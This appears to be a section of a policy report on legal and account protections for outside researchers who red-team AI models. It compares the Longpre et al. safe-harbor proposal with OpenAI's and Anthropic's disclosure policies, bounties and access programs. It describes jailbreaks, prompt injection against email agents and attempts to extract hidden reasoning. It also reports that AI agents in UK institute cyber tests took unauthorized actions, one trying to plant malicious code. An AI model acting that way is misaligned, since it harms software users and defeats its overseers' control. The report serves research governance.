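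The UK government's *Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* gives two reasons for leaving the details to regulations: AI changes quickly, and ministers may need to authorize new testers at short notice. Parliament would not vote on individual authorizations. A minister could attach conditions to them, charge fees, and suspend or withdraw them. The regulations could also make breaching the conditions a crime punishable by a fine.

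Under this scheme, the state would choose the testers in advance, whereas Longpre and colleagues wanted people's conduct to be judged afterwards. The stricter approach is easier to defend for child abuse images because a leaked image causes harm even if the tester meant well. The government named AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation, which works to remove child abuse images from the internet, as possible testers. The act does not exclude universities or individual researchers, but they would need authorization before they began. A researcher who unexpectedly received an illegal image while testing an image generator for something else could not use the defense.

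Authorization also would not replace the developer's promise, because the act provides for defenses to criminal charges but does not override a company's terms of service. If the Internet Watch Foundation tested a company's image generator without the company's agreement, it could have a complete defense in criminal court and still face a lawsuit for breach of contract.

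## The proposed protection from account suspension

A developer can stop a tester without going to court by closing her account. Longpre and colleagues report that all seven developers in their survey used moderation systems to enforce their usage policies, though only OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed this. OpenAI said it used a mix of human reviewers and automated systems for GPT-4, and that prohibited content would trigger warnings, suspensions and bans.

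If the tester with the rare-language trick sends a chatbot 200 requests for propaganda, an automated filter may flag her account before any employee looks at it. If the developer closes the account, she loses this study and any other work that depends on the same model. She may also have trouble signing up again. Longpre and colleagues mention blanket bans on credit cards and email addresses in connection with Midjourney's suspensions.

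The promise not to sue doesn't help a researcher whose account has been suspended but who hasn't been sued. Under that promise, the developer would also waive any terms that prohibit her research, so she could argue that she had broken no rule. But developers' terms often let them close accounts without giving a reason.

Filters also catch people who were not testing anything. In *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, a cybersecurity recruiter describes losing a ChatGPT account after pasting in job candidates' résumés. The recruiter appealed and got what looked like a form reply. Nobody has confirmed the story, but it is plausible because penetration testers' résumés are full of words that a filter might look for.

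Suspensions probably deter researchers more than they deter malicious users. Someone who wants propaganda can try again under a false name, while a researcher works under her own name and has to publish what she did. Longpre and colleagues warn that honest researchers may therefore avoid testing the weaknesses that malicious users exploit. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) describes a similar effect in social media research, where scholars who depend on a platform for official data access may hesitate to publish work using data they collected in other ways.

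### What the developer would commit to

The organizers' answer was the technical safe harbor. In its opening sentence, the company promises to make "all reasonable efforts to not penalize user accounts engaged in good faith research". Researchers have the same duties as under the legal safe harbor. The company then makes four more specific commitments:

- It will not limit research on the ground that the research may be against the company's interests.
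- It will offer a researcher access program with independent, transparent and timely review of proposals.
- It will offer a transparent appeals process when it restricts an account for alleged misuse.
- It will reinstate researchers' accounts if it turns out to have penalized good-faith research.

"All reasonable efforts" is weaker than the flat promise not to sue because a company can decide never to file a lawsuit but can't guarantee that its filters will never flag an honest researcher. The commitments on appeals and reinstatement therefore matter most. The tester would get her account back under them, but the draft offers no refund and no compensation for a missed deadline.

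The commitment about the company's interests would be hard to enforce on its own. Red teaming usually breaches the usage policy, so a company that disliked a researcher's findings could almost always cite a breach. The researcher would struggle to prove that bad publicity was the real reason for the suspension unless someone outside the company could review the decision.

In their launch post, the organizers also listed rate limiting, which caps how many requests an account can send, among the measures researchers need protection from. Even if an account stays open, a low cap could ruin a study that needs thousands of prompts. The four commitments don't mention rate limits by name. They would probably cover a cap that the company imposed on a researcher as a penalty, but not one that applies to every customer.

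The proposal does not require developers to switch off a model's refusals. Testers usually wouldn't want that, because they are trying to learn how the product behaves for ordinary users.

### Review before the research or after it

Longpre and colleagues say the hard part is distinguishing researchers from malicious users. They propose two ways for third parties to help.

One proposed protection is for the developer to let trusted universities, government bodies or nonprofits review researchers beforehand and decide who may test its models. Each organization would receive its own API keys, the codes that identify who is sending requests, and could authorize researchers in its network to use them. The developer could trace any misuse to the organization that held the key, and that organization would be responsible for it.

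The organizers suggested a pilot through the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), a program led by the US National Science Foundation that gives researchers computing power, data and AI models. AI companies were already donating credits through it. NAIRR would help choose the partners, which would include universities outside the United States and nonprofits such as EleutherAI, a research group that builds open models. GovAI, a research organization that studies AI governance, had already recommended in its *Submission to the Request for Information (RFI)* that NAIRR provide infrastructure for studying large models through an API while guarding against misuse.

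Longpre and colleagues also cite a precedent from social media, where the University of Michigan acted as the trusted intermediary for research on Meta's user data. This shows that a large company will sometimes let a university manage access, but testing a chatbot carries different risks from reading data about old posts, because the chatbot produces new material that may include working malware.

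The other approach is to review suspensions afterwards. A researcher who lost her account could appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, and the company would publish its criteria and outcomes. Longpre and colleagues propose this for companies unwilling to share control over access. They expect that visible decisions would let other researchers pressure a company that blocked legitimate work. It requires less of the developer, but the researcher has to lose her account before anyone outside the company considers her case.

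### The procedure, step by step

In an appendix, Longpre and colleagues sketch a procedure that combines the two approaches. Researchers would register their work in advance, and an independent reviewer would hear appeals.

A researcher first fills in a form with her name, API key, institution and evidence of her affiliation, such as a university email address. She lists her fellow investigators, what she intends to study, which forbidden topics she will raise and when she will do the work. The organizers compare the form to those for OpenAI's researcher access program and for a research API that Twitter introduced in 2021. Twitter later shut that API down, which shows how easily a company can end a voluntary scheme. The researcher later reports any flaws through the platform where she submitted the form, so that the company can match them to it.

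When something flags an account, the company looks for a matching form. If there is none, it can suspend the account. If there is one, the company checks three things:

- Affiliation: does the account belong to someone at a recognized academic or research institution?
- Topic: do the violations fit the subject and dates on the form?
- Disclosure: is there any evidence that the researcher has broken the disclosure rules, for example by publishing a flaw without giving the company the required notice?

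Suppose the tester works at a university on the agreed list. She registers a study of refusals in languages with little text online, lists hate speech and propaganda as her forbidden topics, and says the study will run from March to August. In April, a filter flags her 200 requests, and an employee finds her form and sees that the requests match it. She has reported the flaw through the platform and published nothing, so she passes all three checks and should keep her account.

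Even then, if the company still has concerns, it can suspend her and explain its reasons to her supervisor or institution. The organizers don't say what kind of concern would be serious enough.

Suppose a colleague registers a similar study of propaganda. In May he notices that the same trick gets the model to write malware, and he spends a week exploring this. He has a university post, but he didn't list malware on his form, so he fails the topic check and the company can suspend him. He can appeal by arguing that he found the problem during registered work, and the company can ask his department head whether the university supports him. Longpre and colleagues suggest a time limit for appeals, such as 30 days. If the colleague had also posted the malware prompts online before telling the company, he would have broken the disclosure rules too, and his appeal would probably fail.

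Honest researchers could easily run into trouble this way, because red teaming often turns up unexpected flaws. A company could reduce the problem by letting people amend their forms quickly, though the sketch does not include this. A month is also a long time to go without an account that other projects depend on. The organizers do not say whether the researcher could keep using it for unrelated work during that time.

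### Artists, journalists and others without an institution

The affiliation check would exclude some of the people the campaign set out to protect. VentureBeat described the proposal as protection for "researchers, journalists and artists". Reid Southen, the artist who co-wrote the paper, had no institution to put on the form. He also might not have been able to complete it because it has a field for an API key, and Midjourney had no public API.

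A newspaper is not an academic or research institution, and a reporter may have good reason not to tell a company what she is investigating. Academics could also worry about giving notice, because a developer that knew about a study in advance could fix the particular weakness before the tests began or treat the registered account differently from others. The results would then be poor evidence of what ordinary users get. A university or nonprofit could instead hold the registration forms and give one to the developer only after the developer had flagged the account.

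The legal safe harbor depends only on conduct, not affiliation. The organizers presumably accepted an affiliation check for account protection because a company has to decide quickly whether to leave an account open, while a court can spend months examining what someone did. Checking a researcher's institution is faster than examining their conduct, but less accurate.

A partner organization, such as a nonprofit with its own keys, could authorize an artist like Southen, but it would also be responsible for how he used the keys. Longpre and colleagues don't explain what that responsibility would involve. If a developer could cancel all of an organization's keys over one person's misuse, the organization would have a strong reason to refuse people it didn't know.

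The four commitments don't mention affiliation, so a company could adopt them and use a more open procedure. The organizers, however, seem to have moved toward a more restrictive one. In the 2025 brief from Stanford HAI, they describe the technical safe harbor as protection for "vetted researchers".

### The cost of checking, and the risk of misuse

The proposed protection requires people to read the forms, compare them with flagged accounts and hear appeals. Longpre and colleagues suspected that companies' existing access programs had backlogs because few people worked on them. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) found that selection processes may lack resources and that few developers had adequate appeals processes.

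An independent panel could hardly hear as many appeals as Anthropic receives from banned users. According to its *Transparency Hub*, the company received about 52,000 appeals between July and December 2025, or roughly 280 a day, and overturned about 1,700 bans. The figures don't show how many researchers appealed or how many bans were mistaken. They include people banned for reasons unrelated to what they asked the model, such as signing up from an unsupported country.

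Registration would make the panel's workload more manageable, because the panel would hear appeals only from people who had registered. The developer could keep reviewing all other appeals itself. The organizers also expect universities and nonprofits to do some of the reviewing in exchange for wider access. That would save developers money, but these institutions would need staff who could judge whether a set of prompts was reasonable research. The paper contains no estimate of the cost to either side.

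A more serious objection is that a malicious user could register as a researcher and keep misusing the model after being caught by a filter. Longpre and colleagues reply that involving the user's department would probably rule out "the vast majority of malicious actors". That seems right for people who want to stay anonymous, because they would have to give their names and persuade a university to vouch for them. It is less convincing for a real researcher with bad intentions, or for someone who steals a registered researcher's key. The topic check would catch a thief only if they asked for something outside the research described on the form.

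Klyman and colleagues go further and say that safety testing adds no safety risks, because foreign adversaries would find the same flaws anyway. This is a good argument for letting people look for flaws, but it doesn't show that keeping a flagged account open is harmless, since the person using it may want the model's output and have no interest in the flaw.

The risk has also grown since 2024. In August 2026, OpenAI delayed its Astra model after it reached critical hacking abilities in safety tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). A mistaken exemption for a model like that could do far more damage than one for GPT-4. The proposed procedure applies the same three checks to requests about weapons or hacking as to requests that test for bias. A developer could reasonably want tighter rules for weapons and hacking requests, such as an immediate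 pause while someone calls the researcher.

The company can suspend someone who has passed every check, which limits this danger. But a researcher's protection then depends heavily on the appeal, and Longpre and colleagues say only that the reviewer should "ideally" be independent.

### Who chooses the partners

Longpre and colleagues concede that their proposal would have "severe limitations" if developers let only a few universities and nonprofits authorize testers, or left out their critics, so they wanted NAIRR to help choose these organizations.

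NAIRR would be more neutral than the developers, but it also relies on their goodwill. When NAIRR launched in 2024, OpenAI offered up to $1 million in credits for research on topics including safety and evaluation, and Anthropic offered 10 climate change researchers access to Claude, according to FedScoop's *NSF launches NAIRR pilot*. NAIRR might therefore hesitate to insist on a partner that a donor disliked. The organizers' plan also leaves developers some control over access, so a company could presumably refuse.

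Researchers would face a smaller version of the same problem inside the partner organizations. A university that feared losing its access might turn down a researcher's most provocative project. Appealing to the developer wouldn't help her, because the developer would not have made the decision. She would need a way to challenge the university's refusal, or a second organization to apply to.

### Trade secrets

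Longpre and colleagues admit that companies will worry about their intellectual property and sensitive data. Disclosure policies often restrict what researchers may publish about these, but the more people have access, the harder it is to ensure they all comply. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, also warned in *AI System Access for Researchers and Other Third Parties* that outside access could endanger trade secrets and a company's controls against misuse. It concluded that developers needed to vet researchers before giving them access to certain parts of a system, and to monitor and limit their activity.

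Research can conflict with a company's efforts to keep information secret. In September 2024, after OpenAI released its o1 models, some people used jailbreaks to try to extract the models' raw chain of reasoning, which users could not see in full. OpenAI emailed some of them to demand that they stop or lose access. According to 80 Level's *OpenAI threatens people who try to probe new ChatGPT models*, one recipient was Marco Figueroa of Mozilla, who said he had been doing red teaming and was now "on the get banned list".

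The model commitments don't settle a case like this. Figueroa could say that OpenAI was limiting his research to protect its own interests, which the technical safe harbor forbids. OpenAI could answer that researchers must not intentionally access confidential data belonging to others, and that its model's hidden reasoning was such data. A workable policy would have to specify which parts of a system are off limits and let an independent reviewer ask whether a company had declared something secret mainly to avoid scrutiny.

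### Whether anyone has tried it

No developer appears to have adopted the full procedure, in which outside organizations authorize testers or an independent reviewer hears their appeals. Klyman and colleagues wrote in June 2024 that some companies supported a safe harbor, but that many legal teams were wary and several companies had said they would not change their policies until the government made them. The European Union's code of practice later included a ban on account retaliation, but no system for reviewing suspensions.

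NAIRR has grown but has not taken on the role the organizers suggested. The pilot had supported more than 800 research projects and had more than 25 private partners by September 2026, when NSF announced a permanent operations center for it. The center, led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center, will coordinate computing and data, run the program's website and train users. The announcement does not mention authorizing people to test companies' models or protecting the testers' accounts.

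The closest existing schemes are for cybersecurity work. OpenAI and Anthropic both vet people in advance and then loosen some of their models' safeguards for them. Independent researchers and bug bounty hunters can apply to Anthropic's program as individuals, according to the company's *Real-time cyber safeguards*. In that respect the program is more open than the procedure in the paper, which suggests that a developer can vet people without requiring an institution to vouch for them.

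But the companies run these programs themselves, and for a different purpose. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber common issues and troubleshooting* limits requests to systems and data that the user owns, operates or has explicit permission to test. A user checking her employer's network with the model's help would qualify. Neither program would protect someone testing whether the model itself can be prompted to write propaganda, since both companies still apply their usage policies to approved users.

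## How OpenAI responded

OpenAI changed its policy before the open letter came out. The organizers had shown the company an early draft of their paper, and in late January 2024 it added "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" to its existing safe harbor for security work. Longpre and colleagues judged the result "the closest to a full legal safe harbor" among the seven developers they surveyed. They also say OpenAI made the change in response to their draft. OpenAI does not seem to have explained the change publicly, but its timing and wording make their account believable. No other developer is known to have changed its policy because of the proposal.

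### What the January 2024 change covered

OpenAI had opened a bug bounty in April 2023 on Bugcrowd, a company that runs such programs for others. According to SiliconANGLE (2023), OpenAI offered safe harbor to researchers who followed the rules but would deny it to anyone who used threats or extortion. The bounty was for security flaws. According to the program's page, quoted by TechTarget, issues with the content of prompts and responses were "strictly out of scope" unless they also had a security impact that OpenAI could verify. OpenAI's reason was that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs".

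The new wording extended legal protection to some research that the bounty program would not pay for. The tester with the rare-language trick would have had a reasonable claim to protection under it, at least if she worked at a university.

Longpre and colleagues wrote that "some ambiguity remains as to the scope of protected activities", but did not specify the ambiguity. "Academic" could describe the research or the person doing it. If it means the person, it excludes journalists and artists such as Reid Southen, whose work would be protected only if it counted as "model vulnerability research". That phrase might cover every jailbreak or only more technical attacks, such as extracting training data.

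Sources differ on the exact wording. In their paper, Longpre and colleagues also give the second phrase as "academic research related to model safety". A year later, Stanford HAI gave the first phrase as "model issues research" and reported that OpenAI protected academic safety research only "in some limited cases". OpenAI may have revised its text in the meantime, or the organizers may have quoted different parts of it. In the paper's appendix, Longpre and colleagues state that OpenAI's safe harbor covered only security research, but describe the wider one just afterwards. The first statement is probably left over from a draft written before the change.

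The organizers describe the change only as an expansion of OpenAI's legal safe harbor, and do not credit the company with any new protection for accounts. The change also did not mean that OpenAI generally tolerated people who broke its terms, since it accused *The New York Times* of hacking ChatGPT about a month later.

### The disclosure policy since November 2025

Neither phrase appears in OpenAI's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy* as updated on November 20, 2025. In the policy, now a short page, OpenAI says it values "hackers acting in good faith" and invites them to report flaws. The page contains no promise not to sue, no statement that research is authorized under the CFAA, no waiver of the terms of service and no mention of account suspensions. OpenAI still had nearly the same text on its site in mid-2026.

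An OpenAI help page links to the policy and says it explains how to request authorization for testing and which types of testing are in scope. The current policy explains neither, so the help page probably describes an older version.

OpenAI refers researchers to the bounty program's Bugcrowd page for "detailed guidelines and rules". The missing phrases therefore don't prove that OpenAI withdrew the protection, since it may have shortened one page and left the promise on another. Stanford HAI linked to the Bugcrowd page when discussing the wider safe harbor in February 2025, which suggests that at least some of the wording was on that page by then.

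Even so, the move would make the promise less useful. A disclosure policy normally applies to anyone who reports a flaw, while bounty rules are written mainly for people who hope to be paid. A researcher studying propaganda might reasonably not see herself as a bounty hunter, so she might never read the rules.

Another OpenAI policy with the same date separates security from safety more firmly. It covers CVE identifiers, the standard reference numbers for publicly known software flaws. OpenAI (2025) excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and "policy bypasses" from this policy and asks people to report them through "dedicated channels", which it does not name. The exclusion makes sense for a numbering system designed for software, and it doesn't affect anyone's legal protection. But researchers would have found almost no rules on jailbreak testing in these two policies.

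OpenAI has also kept more control over publication than the organizers wanted. Under their draft, researchers could publish after a period agreed in advance, usually 90 days. Under OpenAI's 2023 bounty rules, researchers had to wait for permission from its security team, which aimed to give it within 90 days. Under its 2025 policy on CVE identifiers, OpenAI asks researchers to keep a flaw confidential while it works on a fix and then to coordinate the timing of disclosure. The policy sets no maximum wait, so a slow fix could delay a paper indefinitely.

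### Credits, invitations and fellowships

OpenAI's researcher access program gives approved applicants free use of its API. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Providing Deep Model Access to Safety Researchers*, the program resumed in February 2025 with up to $1,000 in credits, but the standard usage policies still applied.

A grant would therefore pay for a tester's requests but would not permit any that OpenAI forbids. The reported terms don't rule out OpenAI approving a jailbreak study and then banning the researcher for doing it, though that would be strange. OpenAI also chooses which applicants to accept, and Longpre and colleagues say that those without connections may hear nothing back.

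OpenAI commissions evaluations through its Red Teaming Network. It vets the members and decides who gets each engagement, and some members may work as little as five to 10 hours a year, CyberScoop reported in 2026. OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* also invited safety researchers to apply to test the company's next frontier models before release.

In April 2026, OpenAI announced the Safety Fellowship for outside researchers. It runs from September 14, 2026, to February 5, 2027, and safety evaluation is one of its priority areas. Fellows receive a stipend, mentorship and API credits, but no access to internal systems, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship*. OpenAI expects them to produce a paper, benchmark or dataset by the end.

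These programs can make research cheaper and sometimes allow earlier testing, but they do little for researchers whom OpenAI has turned down or who would rather not tell the company what they are studying.

### What the Safety Bug Bounty pays for

On March 25, 2026, OpenAI launched a public bounty for safety and abuse risks that don't count as security vulnerabilities. This was a real but limited change from its position three years earlier, when it said that model safety issues did not fit well in a bounty program.

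Much of the program concerns agents, AI systems that take actions for a user. For example, an attacker might send hidden instructions to someone who has asked an agent to sort her email. If the agent follows them and forwards her private files, a researcher can report the flaw for a reward, provided the attack works at least half the time. OpenAI also accepts reports of agents taking prohibited actions on OpenAI's website at scale, or other actions that could plausibly cause material harm.

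Two other categories relate to earlier disputes. OpenAI will consider rewards for model outputs that reveal proprietary information about reasoning, although in 2024 it threatened to cut off people who tried to extract the hidden reasoning of its o1 models. It also accepts reports of ways to evade account suspensions and bans, which helps it enforce suspensions but doesn't give suspended researchers a way to challenge them.

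OpenAI's bug bounty program offers a top reward of $7,500 for severe, consistently reproducible problems reported with clear recommendations for fixing them, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. OpenAI decides whether to pay and how much. According to DIGIT, it rewarded two reports in the first few days, with an average payout of $500.

Jailbreaks are out of scope. OpenAI's examples are a model using rude language or repeating information that anyone could find with a search engine, which are easier to exclude than the tester's propaganda. She could argue that her discovery leads directly to user harm and has a specific fix, such as better refusals in the language she used. OpenAI says it may reward such reports case by case, so she couldn't count on a reward.

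OpenAI runs private campaigns for the jailbreaks that worry it most. Its *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got GPT-5 to answer all ten of OpenAI's biological and chemical safety questions without triggering moderation. In July 2026, OpenAI turned a later version of this campaign into an ongoing private program and raised the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and those OpenAI accepts must sign a nondisclosure agreement.

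OpenAI offers far more for these jailbreaks than for anything in the public safety program, but only to people it has selected. Restricting access may be sensible for biological weapons, where a published prompt could be dangerous. The need for it is less obvious in research on propaganda or bias, which the biological program doesn't cover.

### Whether unpaid research is protected

When a bounty program lists an issue as "out of scope," it may mean only that the company won't pay for reports of it. OpenAI refused to reward most model safety reports in 2023, then extended its safe harbor to some model safety research in January 2024, which shows that payment and legal protection can be separate. Its decision not to pay for jailbreaks in 2026 does not by itself expose the people who test them to a lawsuit.

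OpenAI's safety program follows the rules of its security program with several additions, according to SecurityWeek, so any safe harbor in those rules would presumably extend to reports that the safety program accepts. Protection for jailbreak testing is less certain. Testers are protected, even though their reports earn no reward, if the safe harbor covers all good-faith research on a listed product, but not if it covers only research into the listed kinds of flaw.

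OpenAI does not say in its announcement of the program whether researchers who test for jailbreaks in good faith have the same legal protection as those who look for flaws it pays for. It could settle the matter by stating that they do.

### Suspensions and public statements

The organizers mentioned suspensions but gave no details. The clearest case since then is OpenAI's warning to Marco Figueroa over o1, which was a threat rather than a confirmed suspension. No public count exists of the researchers OpenAI has suspended since the letter, so it is hard to tell whether its enforcement has become stricter or more lenient.

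OpenAI appears to have made no public statement about the letter. It had no immediate comment for Computerworld in March 2024, and in 2026 it did not respond to CyberScoop's questions for an article on a proposed safe harbor for AI research. In its sharing and publication policy, however, OpenAI had called it "important for the broader world to be able to evaluate our research and products". The organizers quoted that sentence in their paper and said it was unclear how it related to the company's terms of service.

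### OpenAI's policies against the requests

The table compares what the organizers requested, in the letter and the paper, with OpenAI's published policies and program announcements.

| Request | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|
| No legal action over good-faith security research | Safe harbor in the 2023 bounty rules; no such promise in the current disclosure policy |
| The same protection for safety research | Partly added in January 2024; missing from the disclosure policy by November 2025 |
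| Independent review of access applications | No sign of it; OpenAI selects participants |
| No account penalties for good-faith research | No such promise in the disclosure policy or the Safety Bug Bounty announcement |
| Appeals, and reinstatement of researchers | A general appeals process in 2024; no known commitment specific to researchers |

Of the letter's requests, OpenAI came closest to meeting the one for legal protection, but it is now unclear which of its pages, if any, still contains that promise. It has done more to pay outsiders for finding flaws, which the letter did not request. Its own policies offer researchers little protection against account suspensions, although it has separate duties as a signatory of the European Union's code of practice.

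## How Anthropic responded

In early 2024, Anthropic promised outside testers less than OpenAI did. Its safe harbor covered only security flaws, and it reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide who was acting in good faith. Longpre and colleagues reported that its usage policy disallowed "adversarial testing". Anthropic has since begun hearing appeals from suspended users and has run several bounties, some for jailbreaks. But it has kept the discretion clause and still requires permission before anyone tries to jailbreak its models.

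### Changes to the disclosure policy

Anthropic opened a vulnerability disclosure program on HackerOne in August 2024, five months after the letter. The program's policy history, published by Anthropic (2026), shows these changes:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| August 6, 2024 | First version; research that follows the policy counts as "authorized conduct" |
| September 3, 2024 | Anthropic reserves sole discretion and excludes model testing |
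| September 27, 2024 | Testers must label their accounts and requests |
| October 25, 2024 | Jailbreak reports go to a new email address |
| February 14, 2025 | Looser rule on publishing findings |
| October 7, 2025 | People who report flaws give Anthropic full rights to use the report data |
| February 23, 2026 | Reports need a working demonstration of the flaw |
| May 7, 2026 | Program closes and refers researchers to a bug bounty |

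The first version of Anthropic's policy came closest to the organizers' draft. Anthropic promised not to start legal action over any activity that followed the policy, and to make a researcher's compliance known if someone else sued her. It did not reserve the right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith, and it did not exclude tests of its models. But Anthropic may never have intended such a broad promise. The text looks like a template, since it calls the company "Anthropic (VDP)", the name of the HackerOne program, and Anthropic replaced it after four weeks.

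In the September 2024 version, Anthropic reserved sole discretion but said it would "generally presume" good faith if researchers followed the policy and met a list of conditions. (Longpre and colleagues quoted only the part about discretion, so the presumption may be older.) Among other things, researchers must:

- test for the sole purpose of finding a vulnerability and reporting it to Anthropic
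- exploit a flaw only as far as they need to prove it exists
- keep none of the data they collect
- obey all applicable laws
- tell nobody else about the flaw until Anthropic agrees in writing

A security researcher can document most of this as she works, so the presumption gives her something to rely on. The "sole purpose" condition suits academics less well, because they usually also want to publish. The promise not to sue applies only if Anthropic decides, "in our sole determination", that the researcher made a good-faith effort. That clause is hard to reconcile with HackerOne's records, which marked the program as covered by HackerOne's own model safe harbor.

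Anthropic relaxed its publication rule in February 2025, requiring researchers to give "prior written notice" instead of getting its "prior written approval". It added that it fully supported their right to publish and wanted only to coordinate the timing. But unlike the organizers' draft, the policy set no limit on how long publication could be delayed.

The bug bounty that replaced the program pays for flaws in Anthropic's infrastructure and code. Its rules still include the discretion clause and the presumption of good faith. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025), published on its website, has nearly the same text as the closed program's.

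### What Anthropic promises someone who reports a jailbreak

Anthropic's website policy excludes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models", and its bounty rules put jailbreaks out of scope. But in both documents, Anthropic invites testers to email such findings, with enough detail for its staff to reproduce them. For example, a tester could report that Claude, Anthropic's model, writes propaganda when asked in a rarely used language.

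Neither document offers her anything specific in return. Anthropic says it will take all good-faith reports seriously and acknowledge submissions within three business days, but it's unclear whether the three-day promise covers emails about jailbreaks. The promise not to sue apparently doesn't cover them, since the company's entry in Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* states that the safe harbor "excludes model testing and content issues from its scope".

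Anthropic still received the full safe harbor point for that entry. The Stanford center, where one of the letter's organizers worked, awards the point to any developer that describes its policy clearly, even if the policy gives researchers no protection, so someone who saw only the score could easily conclude the opposite of what is in the entry.

Neither document protects the jailbreak tester's account. The safe harbor covers only "legal action", so even a security researcher who follows every rule could still lose her account. The tester's email would also be a written admission that she had broken the usage policy, possibly with enough detail for Anthropic to identify her account. Anthropic has little reason to punish people who send it useful reports, and there is no publicly known case of it doing so. But it has made no commitment, so the tester would be relying on its judgment.

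Anthropic requires security testers to open test accounts with a HackerOne email address and add their HackerOne username to each request. It says this helps it investigate and confirm reports. The labels could also help Anthropic recognize a researcher before suspending her, much like the registration form the organizers proposed. But Anthropic doesn't promise to use the labels that way, and they apply to a program that excludes jailbreaks.

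### The ban on jailbreaking without permission

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024), which took effect three months after the letter, banned jailbreaking "without an authorized use-case approved by Anthropic". The current version, which dates from November 12, 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, bans jailbreaking "without prior authorization from Anthropic". Both versions allow for approved testing, but neither clause specifies how an uninvited researcher could get approval.

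The wording on enforcement has changed more. In 2024, Anthropic said it might suspend users if it learned that they "have violated" the policy, whereas now it needs only to suspect that they "may have violated" it. But it has also added warnings to its list of possible responses, and it says that running into a block is not in itself a violation. So the tester's first blocked request shouldn't count against her, although rewording it to get past the block might.

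The current policy also permits security research within the scope of an authorized bug bounty or disclosure policy, but this exception wouldn't help a researcher who jailbreaks a model. It appears in the section on breaking into computer systems, not the section that bans jailbreaking, and Anthropic's own security bounty excludes jailbreaks.

Anthropic could use the authorization clause to give researchers much of what the organizers wanted without changing the ban. It could publish a general authorization for anyone who tests in good faith under stated rules, which would work much like the waiver in the proposed legal safe harbor.

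### Bounties for jailbreaks

Anthropic has paid for jailbreaks, mostly from people it selected. By August 2024, it was running an invitation-only bounty for safety problems in its released models. If that program existed in March, it may explain why Longpre and colleagues credited Anthropic with a bug bounty in their text but not in their table.

Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* invited experienced researchers to apply by August 16, 2024, to test a safeguard system the company had not yet released. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak, one that consistently gets past a model's safeguards across many topics. To qualify, a jailbreak had to get the model to answer a set number of harmful questions. Anthropic was most concerned about cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It said it planned to open the program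 more widely later.

Anthropic raised its top bug bounty reward to $25,000 in a later round, described in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*. Participants got early access to classifiers that screen for harmful content on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This round covered only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and no longer included cyberattacks.

Anthropic also ran one test that was open to any Claude user. Until February 10, 2025, users could visit a special site and try to get past the new classifiers to obtain answers to eight questions about chemical weapons, according to Kowatek's *Anthropic dares you to jailbreak its new AI model*. Anthropic was evidently willing to let strangers attack a system when it chose the questions and the closing date. The test did not give anyone permission to study propaganda or bias, or to test the ordinary product.

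In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) described its bounties as "private". By July 2026, Anthropic (2026) had dropped that word and listed one bounty for its classifier systems and another for security flaws. The tester's propaganda finding doesn't clearly fit either bounty.

### Free credits and loosened safeguards

Anthropic has given some safety researchers access to Claude since 2022, before it was commercially available, according to its *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI*. Applications were informal at first. Anthropic's *How can I access the Claude API for alignment research purposes* asked researchers to send an email with their institution, role, links to their work and two or three sentences about their plans.

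Applicants to the External Researcher Access Program fill in a form, and Anthropic reviews submissions on the first Monday of each month, according to Stanford CRFM. Successful applicants receive free API credits, but not access to unreleased or experimental models through the program. The process is clearer and more regular than that of the "limited early access program" that Longpre and colleagues recorded in 2024.

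The letter asked for independent reviewers, but Anthropic still chooses which applicants to accept. It favors safety and alignment topics that it considers "high priority", so a study of hate speech in a language with few speakers might not qualify. It also presents the program as a source of credits, not as permission to jailbreak its models.

Two other programs, the Cyber Verification Program and the Life Sciences Verification Program, do adjust Claude's safeguards so that approved customers can do work the safeguards would otherwise block. In a September 2026 approval email, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!*, Anthropic limited the change to one customer organization and the uses described in its application. The company said it would monitor the account and could narrow or withdraw the approval.

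Neither program is meant for testing Claude's safeguards, but the email shows that Anthropic can give a particular customer a written exemption and keep watching for misuse. Exempting registered researchers would require much the same process.

### Invited testers

Anthropic commissions or arranges other evaluations with organizations it chooses, including the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and METR, a group that tests what advanced models can do. Even established testers depend on Anthropic to invite them again.

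In September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving the UK institute pre-release testing access, although similar US organizations had it. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, citing the *Financial Times*, said this was the first time this had happened. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reported that Anthropic said it was working to expand access.

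Weeks earlier, the institute had reported that agents, most of them running the previous model, Mythos 5, took 19 unauthorized actions during its cyber tests. One agent tried to plant malicious code in a real software project. The institute had turned on internet access and switched off Anthropic's cyber safeguards for these tests. There is no public evidence that the report affected the institute's access, though the timing raises the question. Anthropic had also paused some external cyber evaluations after the incident.

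Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to approved partners, which created an even more basic problem for independent evaluators. Both safe harbors assume that researchers can get ordinary accounts. If they can't, a promise not to sue or suspend them doesn't help them test the model.

### Public statements

No public reply from Anthropic to the open letter has been found. The company may have answered the organizers privately, so the lack of a public reply doesn't mean it refused the requests.

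When Anthropic announced its August 2024 bounty, it linked the program to the White House commitments and a G7 code of conduct for AI developers, and did not mention the letter. In 2026, it did not respond to CyberScoop's request for comment for an article on HackerOne's separate proposal.

Anthropic had endorsed outside evaluation before the campaign began. Longpre and colleagues quote a 2023 statement in which the company said it planned to let "an independent, external organization" evaluate its models' capabilities and safety. Anthropic could carry out that plan by inviting one organization, without protecting anyone who tests Claude uninvited.

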